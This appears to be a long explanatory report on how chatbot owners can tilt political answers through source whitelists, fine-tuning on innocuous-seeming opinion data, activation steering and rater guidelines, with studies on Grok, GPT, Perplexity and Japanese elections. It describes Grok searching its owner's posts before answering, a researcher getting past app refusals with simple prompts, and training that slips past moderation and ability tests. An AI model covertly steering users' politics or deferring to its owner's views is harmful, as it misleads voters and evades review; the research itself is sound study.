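On the day of the launch, a reporter put seven questions to the new tool and to Perplexity's public website at roughly the same time. The questions included what happened on 6 January 2021, whether Trump lost the 2020 election and whether the new "Naked Gun" film was good. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reports that Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Social's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public site cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two tools had no sources in common, but in most cases their answers were "generally similar".

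*New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, a Washington Post report (Harwell, 2025), describes the same pattern in more detail. The chatbot answered that tariffs are a tax on Americans, that nobody stole the 2020 election, and that the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments are a potential conflict of interest. Shortly after Trump posted that crime in Washington was "totally out of control", its answer contradicted him, citing a substantial fall in violent crime through 2024. Other answers matched his views, such as that AI is among the most important technological revolutions in history.

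Neither company has confirmed a whitelist. Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesman, first told the Post that Truth Social had used a "source selection" feature, and that Perplexity did not know which websites it had selected. He later said that Truth Social had probably used the feature but that he could not be sure, because Perplexity does not see what developers do with its API. Trump Media did not reply to Axios, and its spokeswoman answered the Post by calling its reporters "partisan hacks". The citations are therefore the only evidence of a restriction. Seven matched questions produced no shared source, which makes it hard to believe that there was no restriction, though a heavy ranking weight could have produced the same list as a whitelist.

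If there was a restriction, it had little effect on the answers, for at least two plausible reasons. One is that a whitelist of websites admits everything on those sites, including ordinary news reports that do not suit the owner. When the Post asked for the best president, the tool named Barack Obama as the living president with the highest favourability, citing a Fox News article about opinion polls. David Karpf, a political communication researcher at George Washington University, gave Harwell a related reason: the owners can claim that what was true yesterday is no longer true, but they cannot change archived statements from earlier years.

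The other reason is the model's training. Perplexity's model had already learned about the 2020 election before it read Fox News articles for Truth Social, and it could use that knowledge when the approved pages were thin or vague. An owner could address the first problem by choosing individual articles, but the second would require a different model or a stronger prompt. The published tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they record only the citations and final answers.

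Most of the published questions also had factual answers that any news outlet would report. A whitelist might well have more effect on a question such as whether the minimum wage should rise, where the model has more room to follow its sources. The tool's answers to the factual questions did not change quickly. The Bulwark, an online magazine critical of Trump, tested it again later, and The New Republic reprinted some of the answers. The tool still answered "Yes" when asked whether Trump had lied about the 2020 election.

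### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

Grok 4 sometimes used an even narrower set of sources, Elon Musk's posts on X. On 11 July 2025, two days after the model's launch, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before replying, Grok searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)". The term "from:elonmusk" limits the results to Musk's own posts, like a whitelist with a single entry. Willison had heard about the behaviour from other users and reproduced it at the first attempt, though Grok did not do it every time. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a screenshot in which the model's displayed reasoning included "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

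For controversial questions, Grok's system prompt instructed the model to search for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders". The instruction did not mention Musk. A commenter in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* wondered whether Grok had misread the word "stakeholders".

xAI's own explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was different. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also knew that it was Grok 4 and that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. This fits an observation that The Decoder reported. If the question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok wrote a longer answer, drew on a range of sources and even made tables of arguments for and against. Only the second wording asks for the model's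 own opinion, and only then does it matter whose opinion that should be.

If xAI's account is right, nobody chose Musk's posts as a source, and the model searched for them because of something it had learned about its owner. xAI responded within days by adding the instruction about independent analysis to the prompt. It announced no change to the search tool, so Grok could presumably still look up Musk's posts if a user asked for them. It is also unclear how much the posts had affected Grok's answers, because Willison and the other users saw the searches but had no version of Grok 4 without them for comparison.

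### Forced choices in 479 American elections

The Convovo study offers a partial comparison of that sort. Besides the recommendations, the researchers recorded what Grok and GPT searched for, which sources they cited and what they did with search switched off. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on the study's public data, gives the method and full counts.

On 21 October 2026, Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom the user should vote for in each of 479 races for Congress and for governor, three times per race. Convovo named the race but not the candidates, and told the models to give one name and not to hedge or merely list both sides. Both models could search the web.

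| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers, such as an independent candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures of 97 and 92 per cent leave out refusals and other candidates. Across all answers, GPT chose a Democrat 75 per cent of the time and Grok chose a Republican 66 per cent of the time. That is still a very large gap for two models given the same question. According to Begeek, they agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of the races.

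The two models used very different sources. Grok cited X in 41 per cent of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 per cent, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent, though it also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more often for positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes looked up the Democrat in more depth and did not search for the Republican.

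Grok does not seem to have a fixed preference for conservative sites. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, which covered the same weeks, it used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. They asked an open-ended question, and only about Senate races, which get plenty of national coverage. Convovo required a single name and included many House races. For an obscure House candidate, a voter guide may be one of the few pages that compare the two sides, and a request for a recommendation naturally leads to websites that make them. So an audit of a chatbot's sources on one kind of question may reveal little about its sources on another.

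OpenAI objected that the API test does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which it says it designed to be objective by default. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse Convovo's question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, independently supports OpenAI's point. The group had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, and AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But Parikh, Convovo's academic partner, told reporters that he had got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts and then received recommendations similar to those from the API.

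To check whether the sources caused the recommendations, Convovo also ran tests with search switched off. In a sample of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and it refused five times. Grok refused in all but three races, and in those it chose the Democrat. In the full set of 479 races, with the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

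The conclusion seems sound for GPT, which favoured Democrats with and without search, but it is much less certain for Grok. The full test both removed search and added the candidates' names and parties, so Grok may have refused because it had no search results or because the party labels made the question look more partisan. Leaving the names out would not have solved the problem, because a model without search may lack information about who is running, which is a good reason to refuse that is unrelated to slanted sources.

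Without a search, Grok seldom picked a candidate in the 441 races, and its refusals don't show whom it would pick. The three Democrats in the smaller sample are a hint that its sources moved it to the right, but three answers are far too few to rely on.

Besides, Grok wrote its own queries. If its training or instructions had already inclined it towards Republican candidates, it might have searched for immigration and crime for that reason, and the conservative pages would then be partly a result of its lean. Instructions are a real possibility because every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) of hidden text, which the researchers could neither read nor remove. That text may only describe the search tool, but it is long enough to hold several hundred words and could also include a line about which sources to trust.

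To isolate the effect of the sources, a researcher would have to choose the pages for the model. The model would read one fixed set of pages in half of the runs and a set with the opposite slant in the other half, while the question, the names and any hidden text stayed the same. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would then come from the pages.

### Open and closed websites in Japan

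Publishers also decide what a chatbot can read, and their decisions could tilt its answers without its owner doing anything. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, argue that this happened in Japan. In 36,300 queries during the last week of the campaign for the February 2026 lower-house election, they asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of eleven parties to invented voters. The models could search the web. Each voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and most also stated a left-wing or right-wing opinion on one of twelve issues.

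The models rarely recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters who stated no opinion. GPT-5 Mini did so 7 per cent of the time, and the others less than 2 per cent. When a voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the party's share of recommendations rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Voters who opposed higher defence spending or a law against espionage got similar advice.

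This is notable because the Social Democrats share the Communists' views on most of these issues, and the left-wing party Reiwa shares many of them. On relations with China, the Social Democrats are a better match for voters who want cooperation. When a newspaper asked whether Japan should strengthen its ties with China, the Social Democrats agreed, while the Communists answered "neither". Yet GPT-5 Mini was 60 percentage points more likely to answer "Communist Party" to a voter who wanted cooperation with China than to a voter with no stated opinion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 42 points more likely.

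Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sites AI crawlers can access. The Communist Party keeps its whole website open to them, including its daily newspaper, *Akahata*, while the large commercial newspapers have put up technical barriers. The party's domain was the second most cited in GPT-5 Mini's answers. When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations, the models often put *Akahata* under news. Miyazaki and Hall concede that this is not simply a mistake, since *Akahata* publishes news reports and signed editorials and looks like any other newspaper online.

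The paper's own data cast doubt on this explanation. Grok evidently got past many of the barriers, because newspapers were its main type of source. Without access to X, it cited the business daily *Nikkei* about twice as often as the Communist Party's site. If a lack of newspapers had led the other models to recommend the Communists, Grok should have recommended them less, but it showed the largest increase in Communist recommendations among opponents of constitutional change.

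In March 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with search switched off. The table shows how much Communist recommendations from the newest models increased when a voter stated a left-leaning opinion.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

The effect persisted without search, but each figure rests on only 48 left-leaning voters, so the small differences between the columns mean little. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of 100 requests without search. A larger rerun, with 1,100 voters per model, gave mixed results for the models in the original study. GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the Communists at least as strongly without search as with it, while the effect shrank considerably in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

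Search may therefore have contributed in two of the models, but most of the models would have recommended the Communists to left-leaning voters without it. The party's open website could still be the underlying cause if its pages were also unusually common in the models' training data, which this experiment did not test. Miyazaki and Hall still have reason to worry that party material will make up more of what chatbots can read if newspapers block AI crawlers and parties don't.

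Another part of the study comes closer to isolating the effect of an owner's choice of sources. The researchers tested two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast with the same voters, one that searched only the web and one that searched the web and X. Adding X changed the parties' shares very little on average. It lowered the share of the governing Liberal Democrats by 1.4 points and that of the Communists by 1.0, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9.

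The shifts on single issues were larger than the average shift because they mostly cancelled out. Among voters who wanted to give up nuclear power, the Communist share fell from about 92 per cent to 67 per cent when Grok could also search X. Among voters who wanted married couples to be free to keep separate surnames, the share rose from about 30 per cent to 46 per cent. New sources can evidently change an answer a lot when they contain something relevant to the question.

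The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. In Japan, politicians of every party use X, which many Americans regard as a right-wing platform, and the left-wing parties gained slightly more from it than the right-wing ones. An owner who had added X to Grok's sources to move Japanese voters to the right would mainly have gotten a few more recommendations for Reiwa, a radical-left party.

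## Fine-tuning on curated opinions

A source list affects a chatbot's answers only when the chatbot runs a search. To get the same opinions in every answer, including those that outside developers get through the API, an owner has to change the model's weights. Fine-tuning is usually the cheapest way to do that.

### How example answers change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning works with pairs of a question and a finished answer. As in pretraining, the model predicts one word after another, but now the words to predict are those of the example answer. The software measures how poor the predictions are with a loss:

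loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is word number t of the example answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that word, given the question and the preceding words of the answer. The loss is high when the example answer is improbable. Suppose an owner's answer to "Should the minimum wage rise?" begins with "No", and the model gives that word a probability of 5 per cent. The word adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability of "No" to 50 per cent, the word adds only about 0.7. The training algorithm goes through the whole set of examples this way, usually several times.

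The model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so an adjustment that makes one answer about wages more likely can also change its answers about rents or policing, even though the formula covers only the questions in the set.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The weights are stored in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W. The rank r is the width of the narrow matrices, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. The company can keep this addition, called an adapter, in a small separate file and attach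 or remove it.

The training takes very little time. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained 16 adapters for Gemma-3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, using sets of 50 to 200 example answers. Training all 16 took 1.3 hours on a single processor, or about five minutes each.

### The first political fine-tunes

The researcher David Rozado built the first well-known example, RightWingGPT, in February 2023 by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his description of the views he wanted it to express, which included support for Christian values and low taxes, and opposition to drug legalisation and big government.

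Rozado selected the answers by hand, partly from views common among Republican voters and from writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He then had another GPT model reword the pairs to enlarge the set. His figures, reproduced in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, were 5,282 pairs and less than $300 of computing for all the trials, training and testing. His brief for the Manhattan Institute reports that the model consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions. He later made a left-wing and a right-wing version of GPT-3.5 for about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. The training material included The New Yorker for the left-wing version and National Review for the right-wing one.

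Rozado wanted his models to be partisan on everything. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) instead tested what happens when a model is trained on a single subject. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. After removing questions that touched on more than one topic, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Llama-2-7B, on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side.

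GPT-4 scored the models' answers as −1 for left, 0 for neutral and +1 for right, so the largest possible shift in a model's average was 2. Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including those they had not been trained on. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some of its rightward shifts were close to 2, partly because it had started on the left.

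A much smaller set of answers was often enough to shift the model. Training Llama-2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its scores on race and the economy almost to −1, and its score on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it clearly to the right on race and the economy but hardly at all on immigration. The model also shifted substantially when 1,000 partisan answers were mixed in among 52,000 general-purpose ones.

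These scores probably exaggerate what users would see, because the test prompt told the models to give an answer that reflected "a distinct political ideology". The scores therefore measure which side a model takes when it has to take one. The original models got the same prompt, so comparing them with the fine-tuned versions is still fair.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, took their opinions from social media instead. They used Truth Social posts for a right-leaning set of 9,000 examples and posts from political Reddit forums for a left-leaning set of 11,000. A large open model, Llama3-70B, discarded posts without suitable political content and wrote a question to match each remaining post. The researchers then used a single processor to train rank-16 adapters for two smaller open models. One of these, Llama3-8B, moved right on the Political Compass Test when trained on the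 right-leaning set and left when trained on the left-leaning set.

Training on text that was not arranged as questions and answers did little to shift the model's opinions. Adding questions changed the opinions, but the models also picked up the posts' style. One of them agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, explaining that "unemployment is a sign of a bad economy". A version of Mistral-7B trained on the left-leaning set called itself a libertarian. The answers became fluent and consistent only when Agiza and colleagues had Llama3-70B write the examples and used a form of preference training. An owner doesn't need to collect partisan writing, because another model can produce it in whatever tone the owner likes.

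### Two hundred measured answers on economics

The partisan answers in those experiments were about openly political subjects, so a reviewer at an AI company might well have noticed them. Graham and colleagues used much more innocent-looking material. They wrote 200 economics questions and answered each from the right, from the left and in a balanced way, always in dry academic prose. One question is about the best tax base. The right-leaning answer is that taxes on consumption are better because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer is that taxes on capital income and wealth are better because the richest people own most of the wealth. An economist could defend either position, and the answers pass the kind of automatic moderation that screens training files for objectionable content.

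The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, with four passes through the data. They then asked the models about ten subjects that the sets did not cover, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 for right to 1 for left. The shift on a question p along a political dimension k is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

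where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. A negative shift is a move to the right. If the original model averages 0.60 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned one averages 0.28, the shift is −0.32.

That is the average shift on criminal justice after training on the right-leaning answers. GPT-4.1 also moved by −0.25 on the environment and −0.13 on cultural taste. Training on the left-leaning answers moved it by +0.20, +0.17 and +0.20 on the same three subjects. Across all ten subjects, the average shift was about 0.2 in each direction. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

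The judge was also a GPT-4.1 model, so the researchers repeated the test without a judge. They gave each model 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option and counted the answer letters it picked. The left-trained model chose the left-leaning option 84 per cent of the time and the right-trained model 23 per cent. On OpinionQA's survey questions, the original GPT-4.1's answers were somewhat closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. This gap grew by about half after left-leaning training and almost disappeared after right-leaning training.

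The models lost hardly any general ability. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the original scored 94.6 per cent, the right-trained model 94.1 and the left-trained one 94.5. A company that ran only ability tests after such fine-tuning would see nothing unusual.

The size of the shift depends on the model. With the same training sets, Gemma-3 moved by only −0.04 and +0.09 on average. Graham and colleagues tested only models that answer without first reasoning at length, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

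### The same examples in a prompt

An owner could also put example answers in the system prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. To compare this with fine-tuning, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They repeated this with five different random selections. The table shows the average shifts. Those for the other subjects are averaged over the ten subjects in Graham and colleagues' results.

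| | Right-leaning examples | Left-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|
| New economics questions, fine-tuned | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| New economics questions, prompted | −0.21 | +0.17 |
| Ten other subjects, fine-tuned | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| Ten other subjects, prompted | −0.01 | +0.15 |

On economics, five examples in a prompt had most of the effect of fine-tuning. On the other subjects, left-leaning examples had about three-quarters of fine-tuning's effect, but right-leaning examples had almost none. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the answers slightly to the left.

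The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a way to preview, without training the model, the direction in which a fine-tune will spread. In these figures, the preview works for the left-leaning set but would have badly misled an owner planning to use the right-leaning one, possibly because opinionated examples encourage the model to take positions on everything, and GPT-4.1's own positions lean left.

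The comparison shows that the same examples affect answers on other subjects more when the model is fine-tuned on them than when they are put in a prompt. An owner who wants conservative answers on tax and no change elsewhere would therefore do better with the prompt. The comparison does not show that fine-tuning can move a model further than any prompt, since the persona prompts described earlier also produced very large shifts.

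### Extreme answers and the "balanced" set

Fine-tuning also made GPT-4.1 more likely to express extreme views. The researchers wrote 85 prompts that probe for far-right views, such as race science, and 85 that probe for far-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer, so the researchers also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each.

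| GPT-4.1 version | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics, ordinary assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |

When the researchers asked the right-trained model what it thought about Black people, it attributed the remaining inequalities mainly to skills and preferences. When told to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that real redistribution of power typically requires violence or the threat of it. But the right-trained model scored slightly higher on the far-left prompts than on the far-right ones, which its ideology can't explain. The training seems to have weakened the model's general restraint as well as shifting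 its politics.

The open questions make left-leaning training look safer than it is. All eight are about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage or women in leadership, where an extreme answer is much more likely to come from the right. None is about landlords or billionaires, though a model trained on left-leaning answers about music called a landlord who lives off inherited property "mostly a parasite".

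The answers in the balanced set weigh efficiency against fairness and take no side, yet fine-tuning on them moved the model slightly to the right on all ten other subjects, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-wing associations. But the original model leaned a little to the left, and on new economics questions the balanced examples moved its average score from 0.54 to 0.50, exactly the middle of the scale.

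The high score on far-right prompts (0.28) is harder to excuse. The model may have learned to treat every position as worth considering, and extended this to claims about race that the original model dismissed. On Gemma-3, the balanced set moved the judge's scores further to the right (−0.06) than the right-leaning set did (−0.04), although the right-leaning set had the larger effect in the forced-choice test. An owner who fine-tunes a model to be neutral therefore needs to test it on other subjects as carefully as an owner who wants a partisan model.

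### When a narrow dataset carries an ideology

Fine-tuning on opinions about non-political subjects can also shift a chatbot's political answers. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about musical taste. In the right-leaning version, the speaker prefers country music to hip-hop and wants children to hear songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy". In the left-leaning version, the speaker calls hip-hop the most inventive genre of the last fifty years. The right-leaning set moved answers on criminal justice by −0.30 and the left-leaning set moved them by +0.20, about as much as the economics sets did. The right-leaning set also made half of the answers to the open questions extreme.

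This probably happened because the model had learned in pretraining which opinions tend to occur together. People who write about music in this way often have recognisable views on crime too. Shifting the model towards that sort of writer makes all 100 answers more probable at once, which is an easier way to reduce the training loss than changing what the model writes about each song separately.

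This works less well when the speaker doesn't fit one political camp. Graham and colleagues wrote another set in the voice of a snobbish professor of classical music. After training on it, GPT-4.1 moved to the right on personal relationships and, if anything, slightly to the left on the environment.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two adapters for Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, one on 99 favourite sports teams from the American South and the other on 98 from coastal states. Terry expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and asked both nine questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9.

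Fine-tuning changed the answers a lot, but in much the same way for both models. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The original model had almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally rated theirs at 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain that rating, some replies defended it, some gave 9 as the correct rating, and some described marriage equality as a basic human right. The coastal model's explanations were even less coherent, and one, for an answer about abortion, included a remark about taco ingredients.

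Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or may have lost some of their ability to write consistently. The format of the data supports both ideas. Every example pairs the same question, "What's your favorite sports team?", with a different short answer. Training on these examples rewards the model for spreading its probability over many short answers, which is roughly what it then did with the political ratings. The sports answers also give no reasons, whereas the music answers contain value judgements and have a distinct tone of voice. The two experiments used different models and tests, though, so the data may not be the only reason the results differed.

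The tone of training text can shift a model's political opinions even when the content is neutral. In another experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 passages of an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. An AI judge rated almost all of the results as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test. The effect was smaller when half of the passages kept their original wording. The researcher also trained a copy of the model on Wallace's text alone, which helps to separate the effect of the style from that of the subject. The experiment didn't test the style of a left-wing politician, so any blunt and boastful style might have moved the model in the same direction.

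An owner can test whether a narrow training set carries an ideology by training two copies of the model, one on the set and one on its political mirror image. If the set carries an ideology, the copies should move apart, as they did with economics and music. If both move away from the original in the same direction, as with the sports teams, the cause is probably something the sets share, such as their format. Coherent explanations of the new ratings are further evidence that the set carries an ideology, since a model that gives incoherent ones has probably become noisier rather than more partisan.

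### Keeping the shift to one topic

An owner who wants to change a chatbot's answers on one subject can try to limit the effect on other subjects in several ways, but none is reliable. The simplest is to mix neutral examples with the partisan ones. Graham and colleagues added 200 answers on topics such as programming and productivity to their 200 on economics. This cut the left-leaning model's average shift on the ten other subjects from 0.20 to 0.10, but the shift remained significant on all ten. The right-leaning model's shift remained significant on only two, the environment and science. This may be because the right-leaning examples work against GPT-4.1's own lean, while the left-leaning ones reinforce it. Chen and colleagues found a large effect even with 50 neutral examples for every partisan one, but they used an older model and a prompt that required the model to take a side.

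Changing the tone of the training answers can also reduce the shift in a model's opinions on other topics. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the friendly style of an ordinary assistant, the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, and extreme answers to the open questions almost disappeared. The left-leaning model's shift on criminal justice shrank only from +0.20 to +0.17. Limiting the training data to practical subjects does little to prevent a political shift. After fine-tuning on only 50 answers to workplace questions, written like the advice of a diversity-minded personnel consultant, GPT-4.1 moved almost as far to the left as it did with the left-leaning economics set.

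A more technical method works on individual neurons, the small units inside a model whose activity determines its output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small open models on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics. They looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the copies. About 4 per cent of neurons differed strongly regardless of topic, and under 1 per cent did so only for a particular topic.

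To test what these neurons do, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning model into the original, left-leaning model. Copying the general neurons' activity moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly changed answers on the topic those neurons relate to. This supports the idea that a model has something like a general political setting, and that training on almost any political topic changes it.

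Zhang and colleagues then froze the general neurons during training, so that only the rest of the model could change. They report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20 per cent, which seems to be the absolute drop on their error scale. The relative drop was larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average error fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Most of the unwanted shift therefore remained, even with the best method. Freezing the general neurons helped a lot when the model was trained on crime, but very little when it was trained on science. Freezing the same number of random neurons did not help.

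Fine-tuning is therefore quick and cheap only if the owner doesn't mind what else changes. The training takes minutes and another model can write the examples, but someone still has to check the new version on subjects that nobody meant to change. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could not detect a shift on a subject they hadn't thought to include. An owner whose chatbot answers questions on any subject has the same problem.

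### Steering a model without retraining it

An owner can also change the model's internal signals while it is writing, and leave its weights as they are. This is activation steering. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. The software adds a fixed list of numbers, d, to the activations x:

x′ = x + αd

α sets the strength of the steering. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to find d, which is to run two sets of texts, such as conservative and liberal ones, through the model and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. The company doesn't have to retrain the model, and it can change the strength or switch the steering off at any time. Golden Gate Claude worked on a similar principle.

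Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. They identified the attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose activations best distinguished the two kinds of text, most of which were in the middle and late layers. They then shifted the outputs of the best 256 heads, a quarter of the total, in a liberal or conservative direction. The model's position on the Political Compass Test moved towards the chosen side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) calculated left–right directions for two other small models and also found the strongest political signal in the middle layers.

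Activation steering is no easier to confine to one subject than fine-tuning. A direction that separates liberal from conservative texts in general applies to every subject, and its effect can vary by question. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites research in which a single steering direction worked on some inputs but failed or had the opposite effect on others.

Steering can also make some answers unusable. Gurgurov and colleagues calculated their steering directions from English texts alone, but the directions also shifted the model's politics in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The steered model gave hardly any unusable answers in English, but in Turkish, steering towards one of the two sides raised the average number from 0.6 to 32.8 on a test of 62 propositions. An owner would therefore have to check every language the chatbot serves.

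## Rater guidelines and reward weights in preference training

Preference training can shift a chatbot's opinions without the finished answers that fine-tuning requires. The model can write the answers itself, and the owner needs only a rule for choosing between them. OpenAI explained in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that its raters judge a range of examples under fairly general guidelines, because nobody can foresee everything users will ask. The model then generalises from those judgements, so one sentence in the guidelines can change its answers to questions that the sentence's author didn't anticipate.

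### From a rule to a reward gap

A new guideline changes which answers raters prefer, the reward model learns those preferences, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When the raters are human, this process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three jobs that raters can do. They can apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or decide on the public's behalf how the system should behave. An owner who wants to shift a chatbot's opinions needs raters who do the first job, and can assign it by asking them a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" The company can also judge some of the comparisons itself, check the raters against these "gold" labels and drop those who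 disagree too often. The raters' own politics then matter less, but still affect their choices where the guidelines leave gaps.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Developers usually fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

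Equal rewards give 50 per cent. Solving for the difference gives the reward gap that matches an observed preference p:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters compare two answers to "Should the minimum wage rise?" Answer A recommends the increase, while answer B sets out both sides and recommends nothing. Under the old guidelines, raters choose each answer half the time. The company then adds a rule against presenting two positions as equal when the evidence favours one, and its training notes give the minimum wage as a case where the evidence favours an increase. Raters now prefer A in 70 per cent of comparisons, so the reward gap between A and B grows from 0 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The arithmetic would be the same if the notes had said the evidence was against an increase and answer A had opposed it.

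A rule can have an effect even if most raters ignore it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to a different bias, the possible effect of raters' stress on their choices. In one of its illustrations, a fifth of the comparisons shift by 15 percentage points, which moves the average preference from 50 to 53 per cent and produces a reward gap of 0.12. Collecting more comparisons averages out random disagreement between raters, but it doesn't remove a shift in one direction.

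The way the company combines judgements can also widen the gap. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently and the company keeps only the majority verdict. If each rater prefers A with a probability of 70 per cent, A wins 78 per cent of the majority verdicts, and the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.29.

### From a reward gap to a changed answer

In the last step, the chatbot could train for reward alone, but a reward model is only an approximation of what raters want. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the reward kept rising after the quality of the answers, as measured by a larger reward model, had started to fall. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is β, and in the ideal case training ends with

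new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

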